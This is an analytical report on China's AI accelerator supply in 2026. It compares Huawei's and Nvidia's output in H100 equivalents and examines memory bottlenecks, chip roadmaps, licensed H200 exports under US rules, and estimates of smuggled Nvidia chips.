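Shipments so far also suggest a lower total. The market research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei accelerators shipped in the first half of 2026, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. To reach 1.5 million for the year, Huawei would have to ship 62% more in the second half than in the first. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* forecasts that all Chinese vendors will ship 2.12 million high-end cloud accelerators, more than half of them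 from Huawei, which implies a Huawei total above 1.06 million. Huawei's actual total is more likely to be between 1.1 and 1.5 million than higher.

Nvidia's output is also uncertain, mainly because its new Rubin generation is late. TrendForce's *Rubin Faces Delays; Blackwell to Drive 70%+ of NVIDIA High-End GPU Shipments* (2026) puts the older Blackwell chips at 71% of the year's high-end shipments. But even if each of the 5.9 million accelerators had only the computing power of a B200, Nvidia would produce 13.6 million H100e, 15 times the median estimate for Huawei. At the extremes of Epoch AI's error ranges, Huawei reaches 6% of Nvidia's computing power.

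### The limit moves from memory to the chip

Nvidia produces about four times as many accelerators as Huawei, and its average accelerator has six to seven times the computing power. In total, Nvidia therefore produces about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei.

That comparison includes memory that Huawei can't count on in later years. Epoch AI therefore makes a second one, for which it counts only Ascends with Chinese-made HBM. This leaves out the stockpile, the smuggled stacks and the 950PR. Huawei's output for 2026 drops to about 120,000 H100e, and Nvidia's lead rises to nearly 200 times. It is the product of two ratios:

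lead in computing power = lead in usable HBM × lead in computing power per gigabyte

The figure for usable HBM already excludes memory lost in manufacturing. Computing power per gigabyte is the processor's computing power divided by the amount of memory attached to it. The table also gives the same calculation for memory bandwidth.

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei (domestic HBM only) | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
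| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| **Total computing power** | **about 200 times** | **about 100 times** |
| Memory bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
| **Total memory bandwidth** | **71 times** | **32 times** |

If Huawei had as much HBM as Nvidia, Nvidia would still supply 2.7 times as much computing power in 2026 and nine times as much in 2028. HBM would still be the binding constraint on the number of Ascends in 2028, but each extra gigabyte would add only a ninth as much computing power for Huawei as for Nvidia. A better processor would therefore be almost as valuable to Huawei as more memory.

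The ninefold lead depends heavily on Rubin Ultra, and Nvidia hasn't settled how much memory that chip will have. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes. On that assumption, its median estimate is that Huawei would produce about one million H100e from Chinese HBM in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. At the end of the error ranges most favourable to Huawei, it would still be more than 20 times behind. If Rubin Ultra had the roughly 1,000 gigabytes originally planned, Nvidia could make only about a quarter as many from the same HBM, and its total lead in 2028 would be closer to 25 times than 100.

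### The two roadmaps

Huawei plans to release a new generation of Ascend AI chips every year and to double arithmetic speed with each of the next two generations. At its Connect conference in September 2026, it scheduled the Ascend 960DT for the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR for the third, according to The Indian Express' *China’s Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*. The 970 should follow in 2028 and the 980 in 2029, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). In the table, the speeds of the 960 and 970 are based on the planned doubling, and the Rubin Ultra figures are Epoch AI's estimates.

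| Accelerator | Expected | Peak speed, 4-bit (trillion operations per second) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 2,000 | 4.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 4,000 | – |
| Huawei Ascend 970 | 2028 | 8,000 | 14.4 |
| Nvidia B300 | Shipping | 13,500 | 8.0 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Late 2026 | 35,000 | 22 |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | 2028 | 38,000 | 31 |

The 970 would be the first Ascend to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. Huawei would then be about four years behind Nvidia, roughly the same as now.

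Before the new dates were announced, Epoch AI expected Nvidia to have a 17.5-fold lead per chip in 2027, which is Rubin's speed divided by the Ascend 950's. If the 960DT arrives on time, the lead will be about ninefold. The 970 could reduce it to about fivefold against Rubin Ultra, but Nvidia's next generation, Feynman, should start shipping in the same year as the 970.

An earlier launch doesn't give Huawei more memory, so it raises total computing power only if the new chip does more arithmetic per gigabyte. If each new chip needs more memory, Huawei could end up making fewer of them. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) notes that Huawei admitted at the same conference that supply couldn't keep up.

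Epoch AI's estimate for 2030 is deliberately generous. It assumes that Chinese companies process 2 million DRAM wafers a month, while other estimates go up to 1.4 million, and that they use 30% of them for HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. It also assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, and guesses that this chip will be twice as fast as the 970 and have 384 gigabytes of memory. Under these assumptions, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100e, or 12–18% of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028. Even if Nvidia's production did not grow between 2028 and 2030, it would still be about seven times Huawei's.

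Even that case may run short of processor dies. If better processes halved the number of logic wafers needed, the middle of the range would still take about 48,000 a month. Morgan Stanley expects all Chinese factories together to reach only 50,000 a month at 12 nm and below by 2030, according to VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc sẽ tự chủ 76% chip GPU AI*.

### Counting bandwidth instead of arithmetic

For generating text, memory bandwidth is often a better measure than H100e, and Huawei trails Nvidia by less on it. In 2026 an Ascend with Chinese HBM delivers slightly more bandwidth per gigabyte than Nvidia's average chip, so Nvidia's lead is 71 times in bandwidth, compared with nearly 200 times in H100e.

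Huawei is three or four years behind, but it trails less in bandwidth than in arithmetic speed, partly because bandwidth has grown more slowly from one chip generation to the next. At Epoch AI's assumed prices of $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, the two chips offer the same bandwidth per dollar.

If each chip is counted by its bandwidth relative to an H100, the 1.5 million Ascends forecast for 2026 are worth about 1.17 million H100s. On this measure, the 950PR's share of Huawei's output falls from 44% to 31%, while the 950DT's rises from under a fifth to a third. Nvidia's output is worth about 21 million H100s, 18 times as much as Huawei's. China's supply is therefore somewhat better suited to serving models than to pre-training them, but it is far behind Nvidia's for both.

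### The other Chinese designers

Huawei's rivals are now too large to leave out. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* lists shipments for 2025. For the first half of 2026, The Standard gives IDC's count for Huawei and percentages for the others, which the table shows as approximate unit numbers.

| Designer | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
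|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 812,000 | 572,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 140,000 |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | 80,000 |
| Hygon | 83,000 | 60,000 |
| MetaX | 66,000 | – |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 49,000 | – |

Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000 accelerators in 2026, including 300,000 of its most advanced models, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in ServerNews' *Cambricon Technologies утроит выпуск ИИ-чипов, чтобы заместить ускорители NVIDIA в Китае*. At its first-half pace, it would reach about 200,000. The same report put the yield of its best chips at only 20% and described the company as competing with Huawei for SMIC's capacity.

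An engineer at a state-owned computing company told a Chinese magazine that Kunlunxin's P800 and Alibaba's accelerator generated text more efficiently than Nvidia's H20, a chip weakened for the Chinese market, when running models optimised for the Chinese chips. World Journal's *華為、百度領軍 中國AI晶片出貨今明年大爆發*, which relays this account, also reports that at least nine Chinese companies have each shipped or taken orders for more than 10,000 chips, and that Chinese inference chips are priced at 30,000 to 200,000 yuan.

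Among the smaller companies, MetaX's revenue rose by 367% to 1.5 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, and Moore Threads' rose nearly nineteenfold to 1.55 billion, according to Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*. If all of that revenue came from chips in the price range above, each company sold between 8,000 and 50,000 of them in the quarter.

The computing power that Huawei's rivals add is harder to estimate, because unit counts don't measure chip speed. If Huawei has about 80% of Chinese AI computing power, as Epoch AI estimates, all Chinese designers together would produce 1.1 million H100e in 2026. IDC's figures imply that Huawei accounted for only about 45% of Chinese units in the first half. If its rivals' chips were as powerful as its own on average, the total would be about 2 million H100e. That is probably too high, since many of the other chips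 are cheap inference cards. The two totals equal 5% and 9% of Nvidia's output.

Because the rivals need the same scarce HBM and wafers as Huawei, adding up every company's production plans would overstate what China can make.

### Why the estimates differ

Forecasts for Huawei alone are fairly close once they use the same unit. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis from December 2025, McGuire assumes that Huawei will produce one million Ascend chips in 2026 in his median case and two million in an aggressive one, split equally between the 910C and the 950. Using the values above, these equal 630,000 and 1.27 million H100e, and Epoch AI's 880,000 falls between them. McGuire assumes more Nvidia chips, 6.75 million, and estimates that Huawei's chips will provide under 3% of Nvidia's computing power in the median case and about 4% in the aggressive one.

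McGuire's median estimate for 2025 appears to have been too low, which is a reason to take the higher estimates seriously. The US Commerce Department had said that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, and people familiar with Huawei's plans had mentioned 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire used 400,000 as his median and 800,000 as a case well beyond public estimates. IDC then counted 812,000 Huawei chips. Its count may include models older and weaker than the 910C, but Epoch AI also puts production at 800,000. The foreign memory stockpile probably explains much of the error, and Huawei can't exceed estimates the same way once the stockpile is gone.

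Counting chips without adjusting for their speed makes China look much stronger. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that the United States would have 14.3 million accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, only a threefold difference. But 1.9 million of the Chinese total were H20s and similar Nvidia chips, and McGuire points out that an H20 has less than a sixth of the processing power of an H200.

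Estimates of market share vary even more, because analysts count different products, use different units and make different assumptions about imports. TrendForce (2025) expected Chinese chips to take about 50% of the high-end market in 2026 and imports such as the H200 nearly 30%. By August, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) had raised the forecast for Chinese chips to nearly 90%, because H200 deliveries remained highly uncertain. The bank Bernstein, cited in ServerNews' *Huawei сравняла долю с NVIDIA на китайском рынке ИИ-чипов*, measures share by sales value and expected Nvidia to hold 30–35% of the market in 2026 with H200 sales and 8% without them.

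| Estimate | What it measures | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| IDC, 2025 | Units, all accelerators | 41% |
| IDC, first half of 2026 | Units, all accelerators | 64% |
| Bernstein, 2025 | Sales value | about 58% |
| Bernstein, 2026 without H200 sales | Sales value | about 90% |
| TrendForce, forecast of December 2025 for 2026 | High-end chips | about 50% |
| TrendForce, forecast of August 2026 for 2026 | High-end chips | nearly 90% |

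The 64% comes from HK01's *瑞銀看高本土算力生態 料2028年國產AI晶片市佔88% 出貨增六倍*. IDC still gave Nvidia 34% in that half-year but didn't specify which products it counted or whether they included smuggled chips. Its unit counts are also hard to reconcile with Bernstein's sales figures. Bernstein estimates that Nvidia and Huawei each had sales of about $8.2 billion in China in 2025. Dividing those sales by IDC's unit counts gives $10,000 per Huawei chip and $3,700 per Nvidia chip. Nvidia's main accelerators sell for more than that, so IDC probably included many lower-end cards.

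### A 90% share of a market short of chips

A domestic share of 90% doesn't mean that Chinese chipmakers meet 90% of the demand:

domestic share = Chinese chips sold ÷ all chips sold

This formula doesn't include demand, so if imports stopped, the share would be 100% even if Chinese factories made no additional chips.

Chinese chipmakers' share of the Chinese market can rise while the total supply of accelerators there shrinks. Buyers in China received about 4 million accelerators in 2025, of which 1.65 million were Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. The article also cites a TrendForce forecast that shipments of Chinese high-end chips will grow by more than 83% in 2026. If shipments of all Chinese accelerators grew by 83%, they would reach about 3 million. If those made up 90% of the market, buyers would receive about 3.4 million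 accelerators in total, roughly 640,000 fewer than in 2025, even though the Chinese share would have more than doubled. To supply 90% of a market of 4 million, Chinese makers would have to ship 2.2 times as many accelerators as in 2025.

IDC expects total accelerator shipments to grow by 19% in 2026, because Nvidia chips are still arriving and Chinese companies are selling many more accelerators other than GPUs. But shipments of GPUs, the type most widely used for training, fell by 26% in the first half of the year, while shipments of other accelerators rose by nearly 80%. Some of those other accelerators are best at running finished models, so the number of units shipped overstates what has become available for training.

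Customers also seem to buy Chinese chips partly because they lack alternatives. In a June 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence survey, Chinese technology executives said 30% of their accelerator spending went to local products and expected 46% to do so over the following year. The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing’s tech push* links the increase to Beijing's order to find alternatives to Nvidia.

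The bank UBS expects Chinese designers to hold 83% of their home AI chip market in 2027 and 88% in 2028, according to UDN's *瑞銀：陸AI晶片規模將暴衝 本土廠商明年市占率超過八成*. It forecasts that they will ship 3.7 million chips in 2027 and 5.5 million in 2028, which would still be 20–30% below demand. For 2027, that would be a shortfall of 0.9 to 1.6 million chips.

UBS attributes the shortage of Chinese accelerators to limited supplies of both HBM and advanced wafers, and expects it to be worst in 2026 and 2027. It expects supply to roughly match demand by 2030, at 10.4 million Chinese accelerators a year, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】瑞銀證券：中國國產AI加速卡市場2030年或達約2萬億元*. This is compatible with Epoch AI's forecast that Huawei will stay far behind Nvidia, because Chinese customers could get all the chips they are willing to pay for and still have much less computing power than American customers.

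## Chips imported under licence

Chinese developers can also import American chips legally. Weaker chips need no licence, but BIS must approve each buyer of stronger ones. In 2026 the approved imports would have added about as much computing power as Huawei's entire output, but only a small part reached China.

### Chips designed around the limits

Under the rules of October 2022, a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded the limits on both arithmetic performance and link speed, so Nvidia could keep selling its best processors in China by slowing the links between chips. The A800 was an A100 with 400 gigabytes per second of link bandwidth instead of 600, and the H800 was an H100 with 400 instead of 900. The slower links did not affect work that fitted on one chip, but they made large training runs take longer.

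In October 2023 BIS dropped the link test and tightened the limits on arithmetic, which ruled out both models. Nvidia's next design for China, the H20, had fast links and memory but only about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the contemporary H200. Sales ended in April 2025, when the US government began to require a licence for the H20 too. The figures below are estimates that ChinaTalk takes from Epoch AI's data.

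| Chip | What it gave up | Units sold in China | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | A third of the A100's link speed | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | More than half of the H100's link speed | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | About 85% of the H200's arithmetic speed | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

Nvidia sold six times as many H20s as A800s and H800s together, but the H20s had only 1.4 times as much computing power in total. ChinaTalk estimates all legal imports, including the A100s sold before the controls and a small number of AMD chips, at about 460,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000.

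Nvidia still sells weaker products that comply with the limits. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of its RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price of over $35 billion, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. That is nearly $12,000 per card.

### Why the H20 served models better than it trained them

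The H20 can read 4.0 terabytes per second from memory, slightly more than the H100's 3.3. But it performs only 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, compared with the H100's 1,979 trillion. The H20 can therefore do 74 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, while the H100 can do 600.

Arithmetic speed determines how long pre-training takes, so an H20 needs 6.7 times as long as an H100 for the same work. To match the 146,000 H100s in the Grok 4 example, a developer would need about 980,000 H20s, nearly two thirds of all those sold in China. The developer would also have to house, power and connect them.

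The H20 is faster than the H100 when generating text for a few users at a time. If each round of tokens requires reading 64 gigabytes of parameters, an H20 takes 16 milliseconds per round and an H100 about 19. With 8-bit parameters, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at 37 simultaneous users, and the H100 is faster above about 45. Long conversations help the H20 relative to the H100, because reading each user's stored record of earlier text depends mostly on memory bandwidth. The H20 also has more memory for these records, 96 gigabytes against 80.

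ChinaTalk calls the H20 arguably more powerful than the H100 for inference. The claim is most plausible for long answers and long conversations, but it doesn't hold for prefill, where arithmetic speed matters most. The H20's bandwidth could also help with generating answers during reinforcement learning.

### The H200 policy

The H200 is good at both kinds of work. It has the same processor as the H100, so it counts as 1.0 H100e, nearly seven times as much as an H20. Its memory bandwidth is 4.8 terabytes per second. The US government barred its export to China until December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers.

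BIS put the decision into effect with a rule published on 15 January 2026. Until then, the agency had presumed that it would refuse such licence applications. It now reviews them case by case for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. According to the BIS statement quoted in Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026), the Chinese buyer must have procedures for screening its own customers, and an independent US laboratory must test the chips' performance and security.

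The testing requirement also lets the US government collect revenue. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to enter the United States for testing on their way to China. Financial Express reports that they incur a 25% tariff on entry.

Two further conditions are meant to protect American buyers. Applicants must certify that the exports won't delay any US order for their advanced chips or divert foundry capacity from chips for American users. Total shipments of a product to China can't exceed half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States.

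The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, works out what this cap allows in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). Nvidia had sold about 4.3 million H100s and H200s worldwide by the end of 2025, and IFP assumes that half were H200s and that three quarters of those went to US sites:

H200s sold worldwide: about 2.1 million

H200s installed in the United States: 2.1 million × 0.75 ≈ 1.6 million

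most that Nvidia can ship to China: 1.6 million × 0.50 ≈ 790,000

Nvidia doesn't publish these sales, so IFP allows for up to about one million chips, including a small number from AMD. The cap is unlikely to rise much because American customers now buy newer models.

A million imported H200s would roughly double the supply of computing power to Chinese laboratories, based on Epoch AI's median estimate of 880,000 H100 equivalents for Huawei alone. IFP's calculation that a million chips would provide about four times as much computing power as Chinese factories could produce in 2026 now looks too high.

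### What Washington approved

Export licences are normally confidential. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a legal power to publish data on Nvidia's and AMD's applications to export AI chips to China. The committee's release, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), reports requests for 3.4 million chips and approvals for more than 879,000, about a quarter. The applications date from December 2025 to May 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*.

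The table combines that article's figures with those from Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* and Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

| Buyer | Chips requested | Chips approved | Supplier of the approved chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 | Half Nvidia, half AMD |
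| ByteDance | – | about 150,000 | Half Nvidia, half AMD |
| Didi | – | about 100,000 | A quarter Nvidia, the rest AMD |
| Alibaba | about 950,000 | 75,000 | Nvidia |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 | – |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 | – |

The number 75,000 recurs because each approved customer could buy at most that many chips, as Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported in May. Tencent and ByteDance seem to have got twice as many by having a subsidiary buy AMD chips as well.

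A cluster of 75,000 H200s could finish the Grok 4 run in about 195 days at 40% utilisation. Tencent's 150,000 chips could in theory finish it in 100 days, but they are a mixture of Nvidia and AMD chips, which use different software and interconnects, so it would be hard to train one model on all of them. The licences therefore covered enough chips for large training runs, though few buyers could have matched even the 2025 frontier with one kind of chip.

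BIS approved more buyers after May. On 14 July, Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters that the new buyers included a unit of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. Tencent was already on the Pentagon's list of companies accused of aiding China's military when BIS approved its purchases, and Alibaba, Baidu and BYD were added in June. These listings could make further licences harder to defend in Congress.

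### Why the approvals didn't become clusters

Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock, according to a letter to the Commerce Department from the House Select Committee on China (2026). Nvidia started making more and had produced about 250,000 by early March, when it reportedly stopped because Beijing hadn't approved the imports. Later that month its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that China had given approvals and production would restart.

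In mid-May, however, Nvidia still hadn't delivered any H200s under the new licences. Chinese firms had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, according to a person familiar with the matter cited by Khaleej Times. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that shipments had begun but were "very few", Shepardson and Freifeld report. Nvidia said in an August regulatory filing that the Chinese government had restricted the licensed sales, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026).

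Beijing wanted to limit dependence on US technology without cutting off its AI developers. In July, The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. For inference, Beijing wanted them to use Chinese processors first. This division suits Huawei and its rivals because their chips have done much better at serving models than at training them, and it reserves inference, the larger market, for them.

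Several large internet companies have since obtained about 10,000 H200s each, according to one of the people CNA cites. The Grok 4 run would take four years on 10,000 of these chips. About 600,000 more H200s, enough for four clusters of that class, were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland.

Buyers in China would have paid far more than the official price. By the end of October, sellers there were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times as much as a year earlier. That is over $112,000 per chip, including its share of the server, compared with the $27,000 each at which Nvidia had reportedly offered the chips to Chinese customers.

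Nvidia's accounts provide a check on these numbers. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to Chinese customers in the quarter ending 25 October, or 2.2% of its data centre revenue. The share was under 1% in the previous quarter, which means less than about $1 billion. At $27,000 each, the two quarters together come to roughly 125,000 H200s at most. The true number may be lower, because the $2.4 billion covers all licensed Hopper-generation products, including the H200, according to Financial Express. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth $16 billion at the same price, so Nvidia can't have recorded most of them as sales. Either it still owns them or the reported number is too high.

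On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. Nvidia hasn't explained the decision or said how long it will last. Beijing's refusal to admit most of the chips would be enough of a commercial reason, but the timing suggests that politics may have played a part. Days earlier, Jensen Huang had resigned over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer under investigation for allegedly diverting chips to China. Nvidia reinstated him later in November, and he maintains that the company complied with all export controls, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Tells House Panel* (2026).

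Congress has since made a quick resumption less likely. Huang argued before House members on 1 December for continued sales within limits, but two days later members of both parties were hostile to him at a public hearing of the Senate Banking Committee. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, as saying of advanced chips going to China that "that door must be slammed shut". The committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department grants the licences, in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

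Chips that Chinese companies design and have made abroad now face similar uncertainty, because the November 2026 rule on remote access also tightened the licence requirement for foreign foundries. Samsung and TSMC have halted some shipments to Chinese customers while they wait for licences, according to a Financial Times report cited by Korea JoongAng Daily.

### Whether H200s for China take capacity from American buyers

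BIS requires applicants to certify that American customers won't lose supply, but its rule contains no method for checking this. IFP proposes one that treats chips in stock differently from chips that Nvidia has yet to make.

Exporting a chip from stock deprives an American buyer of it only if that buyer would have bought it at the Chinese price. IFP finds weak public evidence that American buyers would have done so. Recorded sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, while Nvidia had hundreds of thousands of H200s in stock. On the other hand, the typical price for renting an H200 rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour during 2025, and American online sellers were asking $30,000 to $34,000 for a chip offered to China at $27,000. Large American buyers negotiate private discounts, so outsiders can't tell whether the Chinese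 price was lower than theirs.

The evidence is much stronger for newly made H200s. They use the same eight-layer stacks of HBM3E as Nvidia's more powerful B200, and the memory makers had sold all their 2026 output. TSMC was also short of capacity. In November 2025 its chief executive said demand for its 3 nm wafers was three times what it could make, and 85–90% of the tools on those lines are shared with the 4 nm lines that produce the H200. When Nvidia stopped making H200s in March, it reportedly moved the capacity to its newest chips, the Vera Rubin series, which is good evidence that the two compete for capacity.

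An H200 needs six memory stacks and a B200 eight, so the memory for 100,000 H200s would be enough for 75,000 B200s. Each B200 has 2.3 times the computing power of an H200:

computing power lost ÷ computing power gained = (6 ÷ 8) × 2.3 ≈ 1.7

By this calculation, the United States loses 1.7 units of computing power for each unit that China gains. IFP describes the figure as a maximum because it assumes that memory makers can't increase their output at all. The figure also assumes that memory is the scarcest input. An H200 has one large processor die, and a B200 has two of about the same size. If the wafers for these dies were scarcer than memory, 100,000 H200s would displace only about 50,000 B200s, and the US loss would fall to about 1.1 units for each unit that China gains.

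The ratio also leaves out how much computing power each country already has. The 250,000 H200s made by early March could have displaced up to 187,500 B200s, or about 430,000 H100e. That loss would be less than 2% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026, while the H200s, at 250,000 H100e, equal more than a quarter of its median estimate for Huawei. American buyers could therefore lose more computing power than China gained and still notice it much less. If the new chips are among those in Hong Kong, neither country is using them.

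### Where Grunewald's forecast went wrong

The researcher Erich Grunewald forecast that licensed H200s would account for about 60% of the computing power China acquired in 2026. He expected Ascends made in China to provide about 25%. The rest would come from smuggled chips and from Ascends with illegally made foreign dies. He estimated the total at the equivalent of 320,000 Nvidia B300s, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000.

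His forecast comes to about 730,000 H100e, at 2.3 H100e per B300. The table compares the forecast's two largest parts with the estimates available in early December. The Huawei range is based on an assumed 1.1 to 1.5 million Ascends with the average computing power in Epoch AI's model.

| Source | Forecast (H100e) | Latest estimate (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s | 440,000 | up to about 125,000 |
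| Huawei Ascends | 180,000 | 650,000–880,000 |

The comparison is rough because some of the Ascends contain foreign dies or memory, which Grunewald may have counted separately, but the difference is far too large for that to explain. Licensed H200s now appear to make up at most 16% of the combined total, and their share would be lower if smuggled chips were included. The two sources together come to between 775,000 and 1 million H100e, which is above Grunewald's central estimate for all sources but well within his range. His forecast was therefore much more accurate about the amount of computing power than about where it would come from.

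Beijing's import restrictions explain most of his error on H200s. If the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong had entered the mainland, H200s would have made up about half of the combined total, not far from his figure of 60%. He was right that high-bandwidth memory would be scarce for Huawei, but the company made up for much of the shortage with ordinary memory, its foreign stockpile and smuggled stacks.

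## Smuggled chips and rented computing power abroad

Licensed imports make up less than half of the American hardware that Chinese developers use. Smugglers bring Nvidia chips into China, and Chinese companies also rent time on chips in other countries. Sellers in both trades have good reasons not to publish figures, so all the totals below are estimates from incomplete evidence.

### How many chips smugglers have brought in

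Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e of computing power had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock at the time, roughly as much as xAI had, and more than the approximately 460,000 H100e that China had imported legally.

The estimate combines evidence of diversion and evidence of resale. The diversion evidence covers chips that left legitimate supply chains outside China, and comes mostly from indictments and investigative journalism. The resale evidence covers the market inside China, where selling the chips isn't illegal and reporters have been able to talk to dealers. A smuggled chip is normally diverted and then resold, so both kinds of evidence should give about the same total.

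Epoch AI lists 12 alleged cases of chip diversion, involving about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two of them make up almost 90% of the computing power. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, which Epoch converts to 141,000 H100e. The other involves Megaspeed, the Singapore-based customer under investigation. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 would equal 111,000 H100e.

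Few of these allegations have been tested in court, and some of the chips may never have reached China. In the Supermicro case, the only servers that prosecutors explicitly say arrived there were worth $510 million, but they also allege that most of the intermediary's orders went to China. Epoch AI therefore counts between half and all of the Supermicro hardware, and allows that none of Megaspeed's missing chips may have gone to China. It then reduces the total by about a fifth to account for inaccurate reporting.

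The largest correction is for smuggling that nobody has detected. Epoch's median assumption is that investigators and journalists have found 25% of it, with a range of 10% to 80%. It bases this partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). A simplified version of the calculation, which counts three quarters of the Supermicro chips and half of Megaspeed's, looks like this:

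chips in known cases: 141,000 × 0.75 + 111,000 × 0.50 + 30,000 ≈ 191,000 H100e

after the discount for reporting: 191,000 × 0.80 ≈ 153,000 H100e

including undetected cases: 153,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e

Epoch's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 H100e for this side, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing only the detection rate in the simplified calculation covers nearly all of that range, from 190,000 H100e at 80% detection to 1.5 million at 10%. More indictments would narrow the range only if they showed what share of the trade was still hidden.

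Epoch AI estimates resales by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips. Epoch assumes between 38 and 150 dealers for 2024 and between 20 and 200 for 2025. Sales per dealer are much less certain, ranging from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Epoch then adds a margin for chips that bypass the dealers and arrives at 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

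The combined range is narrower than either individual range partly because Epoch averages random draws from both simulations, so an extreme draw from one is usually offset by a moderate draw from the other. That is reasonable if the errors are independent, but some of the same chips probably appear in both estimates, so the true uncertainty may be wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

### Earlier estimates

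Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made the first widely used estimate at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. They estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a 90% range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk started from that figure and added an estimate for 2025. The table shows the medians that Epoch AI compares with its own. Medians for single years don't have to add up to the median for the whole period.

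| | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 |
| Chips, both years | 378,000 (ChinaTalk) | 466,000 |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
| H100e, 2025 | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |
| H100e, both years | 452,000 (ChinaTalk) | 663,000 |

Epoch's total in H100e is 47% higher than ChinaTalk's. About half of the difference comes from counting more chips and the other half from assuming more powerful ones. Epoch assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or B300s. The Supermicro indictment and a Financial Times investigation both support this assumption.

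The three estimates are fairly close, but they aren't independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch's resale model uses CNAS's range for sales per dealer. A single news item can also change the estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro case became public.

None of the estimates covers 2026. Smuggling grew in 2025, partly because the US government stopped sales of the H20 that April. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of chips into China between April and July. Since then, US authorities have broken up several large operations, which may have reduced the flow. Asking prices for H200 servers in China had tripled by October 2026, which fits a drop in supply, but rising demand could also have caused the increase.

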